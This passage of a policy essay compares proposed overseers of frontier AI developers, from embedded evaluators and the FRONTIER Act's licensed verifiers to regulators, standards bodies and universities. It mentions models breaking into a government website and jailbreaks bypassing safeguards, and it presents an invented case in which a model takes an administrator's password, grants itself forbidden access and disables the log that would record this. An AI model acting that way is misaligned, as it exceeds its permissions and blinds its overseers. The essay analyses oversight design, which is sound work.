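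OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information but may not suppress a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions, according to Zvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. The rule for conversations is stricter. If an engineer mentioned that somebody had switched off a monitor for a week, Apollo could publish this only if OpenAI formally confirmed it or Apollo established it independently. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could say so and explain how that limited its conclusions.

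Critics judged these terms against Altman's promise of access like an employee's. OpenAI pre-approves the staff Apollo may interview, and Apollo must involve the company before having a substantive conversation with anyone else. Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told Huo that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees at all, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Korbak called the September promise an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI now wanted to abandon quietly. METR had proposed a broad survey of bad behaviour across the company's models, and OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the agreed scope was narrower.

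OpenAI replied that the industry has no standards for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to people not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, said the company was giving assessors deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

The agreements improve on the four days SecureBio had with Astra, because six people who spend four months with training records can find things that no customer could. Still, the agreements don't deliver what Altman promised. Zvi welcomed the choice of assessors but pointed out that none of them will check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. An assessor with a list of approved contacts also has to know whom to ask, while an ordinary employee could hear about a problem by accident. The academics in the Meta election studies had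 a similar difficulty.

### Why the work went to small evaluators

Earlier contact with the companies is probably the main explanation. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing*, the company has let outsiders test early versions of its models since GPT-4, and METR contributed to its assessment of GPT-5. By the time of the Hugging Face attack, METR had also reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports and tested the company's systems for monitoring agents, so a developer that needed help within weeks already knew whom to ask. OpenAI also had ties with 15 research institutions through its consortium, but it had set up the consortium to support their research.

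The evaluators could also start quickly. Apollo's four months is about as long as a university semester, and the academics who know most about AI spend semesters teaching. Some of the work is awkward for a university to approve. One evaluator told Axios that to test responsibly whether models can exploit unpublished software flaws, his team would have to buy information about such flaws for $50,000 to $100,000 each, in a market where the Russian and North Korean governments also bid. A small organisation can decide in a few days whether to do this, while a university would have to involve its lawyers, purchasing office and probably its president.

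METR holds its position partly because companies don't pay for its work and so have no payment to defend. But outside overseers did not have to be small non-profits. Accenture is enormous, Apollo has become a company, and OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, according to a press report that Zvi cited. Goodfire reportedly turned the offer down, but it is still an odd choice of independent assessor because OpenAI recently wanted to own it.

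The evidence only partly supports a more cynical explanation, that developers prefer examiners who are too weak to bargain. Developers did set most of the terms, and Kevin Werbach, who directs a centre on accountable AI at the University of Pennsylvania, told CNBC that the field of evaluators is "not robust enough right now". But OpenAI chose METR in November even though METR had published its criticism of Anthropic's reasoning in May, which suggests that OpenAI did not want only compliant assessors.

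Universities had not put forward an obvious alternative. Neither Arpaci-Dusseau nor the Buffalo participants offered a team that could work in a developer's offices for four months. Universities also attract fewer new AI PhDs than industry does. According to Robbins, academia's share in the United States and Canada has risen to almost 32%, but nearly 63% still go to industry.

Some academics take part through the evaluators. Jacob Steinhardt, a statistician from the University of California, Berkeley, and Sarah Schwettmann, a researcher from MIT, founded Transluce in 2024. Their academic training helps them judge OpenAI's tests, but Transluce negotiated the agreement and will publish whatever results it can under its own name. Neither Berkeley nor MIT has a duty to defend those results if OpenAI objects to them.

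## How universities compare with the other proposed overseers

After the 2026 incidents, most of the politicians, executives and scientists who wanted stronger oversight proposed giving the job to somebody other than a university. By December the six main candidates were a government regulator, a government testing institute, licensed private verifiers, audit non-profits, a standards body run by the developers, and an international institution. Several of these exist only as proposals.

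### A government regulator

In June 2026 a prototype OpenAI model broke into a restricted part of an Australian government health website. OpenAI did not tell the government until September, when it emailed a general inbox that staff checked once a day, according to The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt 'mandatory' AI safeguards* (2026). On November 10 Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced a new regulator for frontier developers. Companies would have to secure their models, manage serious risks, allow independent evaluation and report incidents quickly. The country's AI safety institute would supply technical expertise. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) noted that the government had not yet published a draft law or said which companies it would cover.

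American plans range from Senator Bernie Sanders's bill for a Department of Artificial Intelligence to a narrower proposal from the developer Anthropic (2026). Anthropic's policy framework, published in June, would require testing by companies that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. These companies would test for the risks of assistance with biological weapons, hacking, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other dangers worse. An independent evaluator would then publish a review of each company's risk report.

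Anthropic also set out, as an option for lawmakers, four grounds on which an agency could act:

- the company did not complete or publish the required reports;
- the evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest;
- the evaluator had too little time or access;
- the company or the evaluator found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards.

The agency could fine the company, forbid further releases until it corrected the problem or, in extreme cases, restrict a model already in use.

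The main objection to a regulator is that officials may misjudge the technology or use their power for political ends. Anthropic had reason to worry about this, given the Commerce Department's export-control order that same month. Its proposal addresses this by letting the agency act only on the listed grounds, and perhaps only through a court. This protects companies from arbitrary decisions, but a lenient evaluator could leave the agency with no grounds to act.

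Another bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down a powerful system after an incident. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack. However, Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) pointed out that the bill excludes incidents during structured testing and covers only systems that a company offers to others. The Hugging Face attack began in a structured test of an unreleased model.

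Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, but a Republican president can still veto their bills. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) therefore described the scope and timing of any new law as uncertain.

### Government testing institutes

Britain's institute, which began with £100 million of public money, is the best-known alternative to a full regulator. In 2024 it and its American counterpart tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release. They found that publicly known jailbreaks bypassed the built-in safeguards in most cases, and published this after the model went on sale. The institutes had the access and skill to find the problem, but no power to delay the product.

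Access under a voluntary agreement is also easy to lose. In 2026 the US government blocked the British institute's access to American models until October. A foreign institute therefore needs permission from both the developer and the developer's government. A British university would need the same permissions and would have less diplomatic help in getting them.

Industry insiders doubt that the American institute, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has enough money and expertise to examine the newest models, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026). Supporters can reply that a government could fix this with a larger budget.

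### Private verifiers with a state licence

Some lawmakers want government-licensed private organisations to examine developers. The most detailed plan is the *FRONTIER Act*, which Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in the US House of Representatives in July 2026.

1. The Commerce Department licenses verifiers after checking their methods, staff and independence from the AI industry.
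2. A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years hires a verifier for continuous assessment.
3. The verifier can ask for unredacted records, access to systems and interviews with staff. It also examines models that the company uses only internally.
4. At least every six months, the verifier reports to the company and the government at the same time. The company has 14 days to respond to its recommendations.
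5. If the verifier concludes that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must tell the commerce secretary within 72 hours. The secretary can suspend the model's development, release or internal use.

A provisional suspension lasts up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, after which the secretary must make a new finding to renew it, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026).

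The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a material risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion of damage, in one incident. The verifier must judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh that risk. If a model had a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion of damage and would probably bring $20 billion of benefits, a verifier who simply multiplied the damage by its probability would put the expected loss at $10 billion and approve the model. Many people would not accept that risk, and software engineers have no special expertise in deciding whether people should.

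Fathom, the non-profit that developed this approach, argued that competing verifiers could improve their methods faster than Congress could rewrite a law. It also wanted the government to be able to make companies fix weaknesses earlier, before a catastrophe is imminent (Fathom, 2026). Germer (2026), an accountant, similarly argued in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI* that oversight begins too late without truly independent verification and records made at the time of the events. OpenAI supports the bill's independent audits but has not endorsed the whole bill, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*.

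A shortage of verifiers could also delay every company that needs one. Amuse on X's *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, a commentator's newsletter, compared this to a city where only three firms may inspect bridges. To address this, the bill provides for an annual study of the market by Congress's auditors, which would reveal a shortage but not end it. The newsletter also reported that Representative Josh Gottheimer wants the government to review the most advanced models itself because he thinks private audits alone are inadequate.

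States have tried similar ideas. An early version of California's SB 813 would have let the attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI developers, and would have given certified developers a defence against some lawsuits. Companies would have had equally strong reasons to take part and to look for an easy certifier. The FRONTIER Act instead gives broad legal immunity to the verifiers. Illinois has already passed its audit law, SB 315.

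As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would have overridden state laws such as SB 315. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), Trahan released a summary in November of a revised version that would let stricter state laws stand. The full text had not appeared by the end of the month. If Congress does not pass the bill before its term ends in January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

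### Audit non-profits and the four levels of assurance

METR and similar organizations already examine frontier developers, so relying on them would not require waiting for a new institution. Brundage and colleagues want many more such auditors, both non-profit and commercial, and have proposed four AI Assurance Levels as a common way to show how much confidence an audit deserves.

| Level | What the auditor can establish | Status |
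|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mainly the properties of a particular system, with heavy reliance on what the company provides | The best of current practice; proposed as the minimum for frontier AI |
| 2 | Risks across the company, with more confidential information and less reliance on its statements | Near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| 3 | A fuller picture that takes even less on trust | Not yet feasible |
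| 4 | That the company has not deceived the auditor about anything important | Not yet feasible |

SecureBio's four days with OpenAI's Astra model would be level 1 at best. Apollo Research's four months at OpenAI, with access to training records and suspicious incidents, have some features of level 2 but cover only part of the company's risks. Under these levels, a company could not present a brief test as equivalent to a deep investigation just because outsiders carried out both.

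Critics usually object that these auditors depend on companies for access and on a few donors for money, and that nobody checks their work. Brundage and colleagues proposed an "auditor of auditors", a non-profit that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation and whose standards would need government approval. They based it on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created after the Enron scandal. They also suggested that governments require audits when they buy AI, which would make refusing an audit expensive for developers.

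### The developers' standards body

On September 15, OpenAI confirmed that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The body would be modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that polices American stockbrokers. Stan (2026) noted in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that the companies had first wanted federal oversight. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported that they now planned to go ahead without the government and hoped to launch by early 2027. The body does not appear to have launched by early December.

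The proposed body is provisionally called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. The fullest account of the plan is in 李 (2026), *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*. The authority would support outside testing of models before release, set rules for reporting incidents, spell out what companies' voluntary promises require, and accredit auditors. The planners had not decided whether it would test models itself. They expected to leave Meta and many developers of open models out of the first round of evaluations.

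The companies' best argument is that they understand the technology and can agree on rules while Congress is still debating them. According to 李, the White House considered a joint public-private body, dropped the idea after Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang objected, and then told the three companies to agree among themselves first.

The comparison with FINRA is weak on enforcement. American law requires most stockbrokers to join FINRA, which can fine them or expel them from the business. A government agency supervises FINRA. An AI company that objected to a penalty could leave a voluntary body and keep selling its products. Competitors also fear that the three largest developers will write rules that smaller companies cannot afford to follow.

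Accreditation creates another problem. The planners had considered METR's founder, Beth Barnes, as a scientific adviser, although 李 cautioned that they had not formally approached everyone on their list. If she accepted, the head of a leading evaluator would advise the body that accredits evaluators, and the developers those evaluators examine would control that body.

### An international institution

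In September 2026, 20 countries called for an international institution to oversee advanced AI. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and others made a similar request in October. They argue that a dangerous model can harm people everywhere, and that a country may hesitate to restrain its own developers if rivals abroad carry on.

Supporters often point to the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. The agency cannot punish a country itself, but its board can report a violation to the UN Security Council. Before 1991, its inspectors visited the sites Iraq had declared and missed a secret weapons programme. The agency later won wider rights to visit undeclared sites in countries that agreed to them. An AI inspector who saw only the models a developer chose to declare could miss others in the same way.

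AI would be harder to inspect than uranium, because a company can copy a model's weights in hours and store them anywhere. Countries that distrust each other would probably want something like level 4 assurance, which does not exist yet. The United States, home to most of the leading developers, also voted against the UN's much weaker scientific panel. The best reply to these objections is that negotiations take years, so governments should start before the technical problems are solved.

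### Who should pay the examiner

All these bodies need money from someone who may have an interest in their conclusions. The standard cautionary example is Arthur Andersen, which Enron paid about $25 million for its audit and $27 million for consulting and other work in 2000. A ban on consulting would have removed the more obvious conflict of interest, but Andersen could still have lost about $25 million a year in audit fees by upsetting Enron.

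Koivula and Tlaie proposed that AI companies pay into a common fund, which would choose and pay the assessors. Each company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, which is about $10 million to $50 million a year for companies that spend $19 billion to $100 billion. Each contribution would cover one to five of the most expensive model tests estimated earlier. An independent non-profit would run the fund and rotate assessors so that none grew too close to one company.

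Anthropic also supported pooled funding and worried about "evaluator shopping", in which companies look for the most lenient examiner. It suggested that a government agency could rate evaluators and assign the best ones to developers at random, especially in the most serious cases.

Pollution control provides good evidence for this kind of reform. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their emissions. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the state regulator on an experiment with 473 factories. For a randomly chosen group, the regulator assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had some readings checked. Later it also paid auditors more for accuracy. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories reduced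 their pollution.

The experiment tested several changes together, so its results don't isolate the effect of random assignment. Measuring smoke is also simpler than judging whether a model would deceive people, and a second AI evaluator can't always tell whether the first was right. Even so, the result is a strong argument against the FRONTIER Act's arrangement, in which each developer chooses its own verifier. The bill requires rules on conflicts of interest and funding but does not provide for a common fund or random assignment.

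A compulsory levy would stop companies from withdrawing their money, but evaluators would still need a developer's permission to see its next model, however they were funded. A fund would work best alongside a legal right of access.

### The candidates on the five tests

The table compares the six rivals with a typical research university. The entries for bodies that do not exist describe the proposals.

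| Overseer | Independence | Access | Competence | Capacity | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University | Varied income, but many ties | By invitation, except to public products | Very broad; few engineers | Slow without permanent staff | Can publish |
| Government regulator | Strong towards companies, weak towards politicians | By law | Needs to recruit or borrow | Depends on budget | Can fine and perhaps block |
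| Government testing institute | As for a regulator | Voluntary in Britain and the US | Strong, especially on weapons | Permanent staff | Advice |
| Licensed verifier | Developer chooses and pays | By law, on request | Condition of the licence | Uncertain | Can alert the government |
| Audit non-profit | Few donors; sometimes no fees | By invitation | Strong but narrow | Fast and small | Can publish, often after redaction |
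| Developers' standards body | Weak | Whatever members agree | Strong | Potentially large | Undecided |
| International institution | Many governments | Would need a treaty | Would need to recruit | Probably slow | Through national governments |

A university is more independent than a small non-profit in that it does not rely on evaluations for its income, but it has more outside ties to declare. Public officials do not need a developer's money, but ministers may want a national company to succeed. A licensed verifier loses a client if it is too strict, although it may lose its licence if it is too lenient. The developers' standards body is the least independent because the companies it would judge are creating it. An international institution would divide political influence among many countries, though its largest funders could still put pressure on it.

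An overseer's access to information depends mainly on the law. A regulator or licensed verifier could demand information that a university or non-profit can only request, though even a verifier would have to know what to ask for. The British and American institutes have no legal right to demand information, and an international institution would have one only in countries that accepted it. Members of the developers' body might share a great deal with it, but they could change the terms on which they share it.

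Universities have the widest expertise, which would help them judge benefits and catastrophic risks. Non-profits have more recent experience of frontier models, and government institutes can consult people with security clearances. The developers' body could borrow staff who built the models. A new regulator or international institution would have to compete for the same people. Under the FRONTIER Act, a verifier would need adequate staff and methods to get a licence.

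The non-profits are quickest to start, but they are small. Government institutes and regulators can keep permanent teams if politicians keep funding them. Nobody knows how many verifiers would apply for a licence. Companies could easily afford a large standards body, while many states would have to agree on the budget and appointments of an international body. A university has thousands of employees, but most already teach and do research full-time.

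Only public authorities could be sure of stopping a release against the developer's wishes. A verifier's warning could lead them to order a stop, whereas institutes, universities and non-profits would have to rely on persuasion through their advice, papers or reports. Developers could give their own oversight body a veto by contract, but they have not announced such a veto. An international institution would need a national government to carry out its decision.

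### An invented case, three weeks before release

Larkspur, an invented developer, plans to release a model in three weeks. Four of its engineers run a confidential test in which they ask the model to speed up a copy of a customer's database. The model finds an administrator's password, gives itself access its instructions did not allow, and switches off the log that would have recorded this. Nobody is hurt. The engineers want to delay the release, but their managers think the fault can be fixed in two days.

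Suppose that each proposed body exists and covers Larkspur.

| Overseer | Who learns of it | Who judges it | Who may publish | Who can stop the release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University | Nobody there, unless someone shares the records | Academics with the records | The university, unless it signed a confidentiality agreement | Larkspur |
| Regulator on Anthropic's plan | The evaluator, if it asks; the agency through reports | The evaluator | Larkspur and the evaluator | The agency or a court, on listed grounds |
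| British testing institute | The institute, if Larkspur tells it or its own tests find the fault | The institute's staff | The institute, within its agreement | Larkspur |
| Licensed verifier | The verifier, if it asks; perhaps the Commerce Department | The verifier | Larkspur, with redactions | The commerce secretary, if catastrophe is imminent |
| Audit non-profit | Its staff, if their contract covers the test | Its researchers | The non-profit, after redaction | Larkspur |
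| Developers' standards body | The body, if its rules require a report | Probably an accredited auditor | Undecided | Larkspur, unless members agree otherwise |
| International institution | Inspectors or a national government, if a treaty requires it | Inspectors | Whoever the treaty allows | A national government |

Under the FRONTIER Act, Larkspur would first have to decide whether this was a "critical safety incident". The definition includes loss of control. It also includes deception that subverts a developer's monitoring outside a test meant to provoke it, if the deception shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. The incident might qualify, because Larkspur was testing database work rather than trying to provoke deception. The company would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department about a qualifying incident, but the department might hear nothing at this stage if Larkspur's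 lawyers decided that this one didn't qualify.

Suppose the verifier asks the right question and concludes on day 5 that its last favourable assessment no longer holds. It has until day 12 to report to Larkspur and the department. Larkspur then has until day 19 to reply, and the verifier has until day 26 to judge the reply. The release is on day 21, and the bill does not require Larkspur to wait. A quick verifier could finish sooner, and the department could order an extra assessment. But the secretary could suspend the release only after finding an imminent catastrophic risk, and one altered log in a copied database probably does not meet that test. The public might not learn of the verifier's warning, because the bill requires companies to publish redacted versions of regular assessments but not of these supplementary reports.

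Anthropic's plan would give the evaluator more freedom to publish. But the agency's power to act on dangerous models covers them "as deployed", so it might have to wait until Larkspur released this one. Lieu's bill would not help, because the incident happened in a structured test and the model is not yet on sale.

The British institute or a non-profit might do better in practice. Three weeks is enough for some useful tests, and a company that had invited outsiders in would be embarrassed to ignore them. But if Larkspur kept the result to itself, the outside testers would have to rediscover the fault. The developers' body and the international institution would probably be too slow unless they already had staff inside the company.

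A university would be in the weakest position before the release. Its position would improve afterwards, because its researchers could buy access like any other customer, give the model similar tasks and publish the results. But by then Larkspur's customers would be using the model on their own databases.

### What universities could add to the other bodies

A university without the power to stop a release could still improve the decision by doing part of the work for a body that has that power, much as the experts on the EU's scientific panel do.

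#### Checking the evaluators' methods

Universities could test whether auditors are competent. Outside organisations already test medical laboratories by sending them samples with known contents and checking their answers. Researchers can test AI auditors in a similar way by planting a fault in a model and asking the auditors to find it. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams to investigate it. The three teams that had the model's weights and training data found the goal, but the fourth, which could only send the model questions, did not.

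A university could set these exercises for licensed verifiers on small open models, so it would not need a frontier developer's computers or secrets. The results could help the government decide when to revoke a verifier's licence, which the FRONTIER Act requires if the verifier's methods become obsolete. The bill also provides for expert panels to advise on issuing and revoking licences. Academics could sit on these panels and help choose the verifiers without having to examine every model themselves. A verifier might learn to pass the exercises without getting better at real audits, so the university would have to keep changing the planted faults.

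#### Training staff and taking on specialist work

Every other proposed overseer needs people who can examine frontier models. Universities could train them through degrees that combine machine learning, security and auditing, with a placement at an evaluator. Developers might then hire the graduates by offering higher salaries than overseers do. A government could reduce this loss by paying for the degree in return for a few years of public service, as some countries do with doctors. These degrees would increase the number of evaluators without requiring universities to judge companies themselves.

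University laboratories could also take on specialist tasks. The FRONTIER Act would let a verifier subcontract part of an assessment, so a biosecurity laboratory could study whether a model helps people make pathogens while the verifier handled everything else. The verifier would remain responsible for the report, and the laboratory would have to meet the same rules on confidentiality and conflicts of interest. The bill does not clearly state that the verifiers' legal immunity covers subcontractors, so a cautious university would want Congress to add this.

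#### Second opinions and appeals

The US Food and Drug Administration's advisory panels are a useful precedent for second opinions. The agency often asks outside experts, many of them academics, to vote in public on a new drug, and then makes its own decision. Audrey Zhang, Jason Schwartz and Joseph Ross found that the agency disagreed with its panels after 22% of 376 meetings between 2008 and 2015, usually by making a more restrictive decision.

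The agency was more permissive with Aduhelm, a treatment for Alzheimer's disease. In November 2020, ten panel members voted that the main trial did not provide enough evidence that the drug worked, one was uncertain and none voted in favour. The agency approved it the following June, and three panel members resigned in protest. The panel could not block the approval, but its vote gave doctors and insurers a clear reason to doubt the decision. The manufacturer announced in 2024 that it would discontinue Aduhelm.

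An AI regulator could use a similar panel when a developer and an evaluator disagree. In the Larkspur case, it might choose five academics by lot from an approved list on day 5, let them read the test records at Larkspur's offices and ask for a vote by day 15. The regulator would make the final decision and publish its reasons if it overruled the panel. Such a panel could also hear an appeal from a company that thought the regulator had been too strict, if none of its members had advised on the original decision.

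Such a panel would give the regulator expert advice without asking voters to accept rule by professors. It would need a law that lets the regulator delay the release while the panel works, and universities would have to excuse members from teaching at a few days' notice. It would also need a large list of candidates. If 58 of 100 candidates had ever received company support, the same share as in the Abdallas' sample, excluding them all would leave 42, some of them specialists in the wrong subject. Excluding only those funded in the past five years would leave more people to choose from, and the regulator could publish members' remaining ties alongside their votes.
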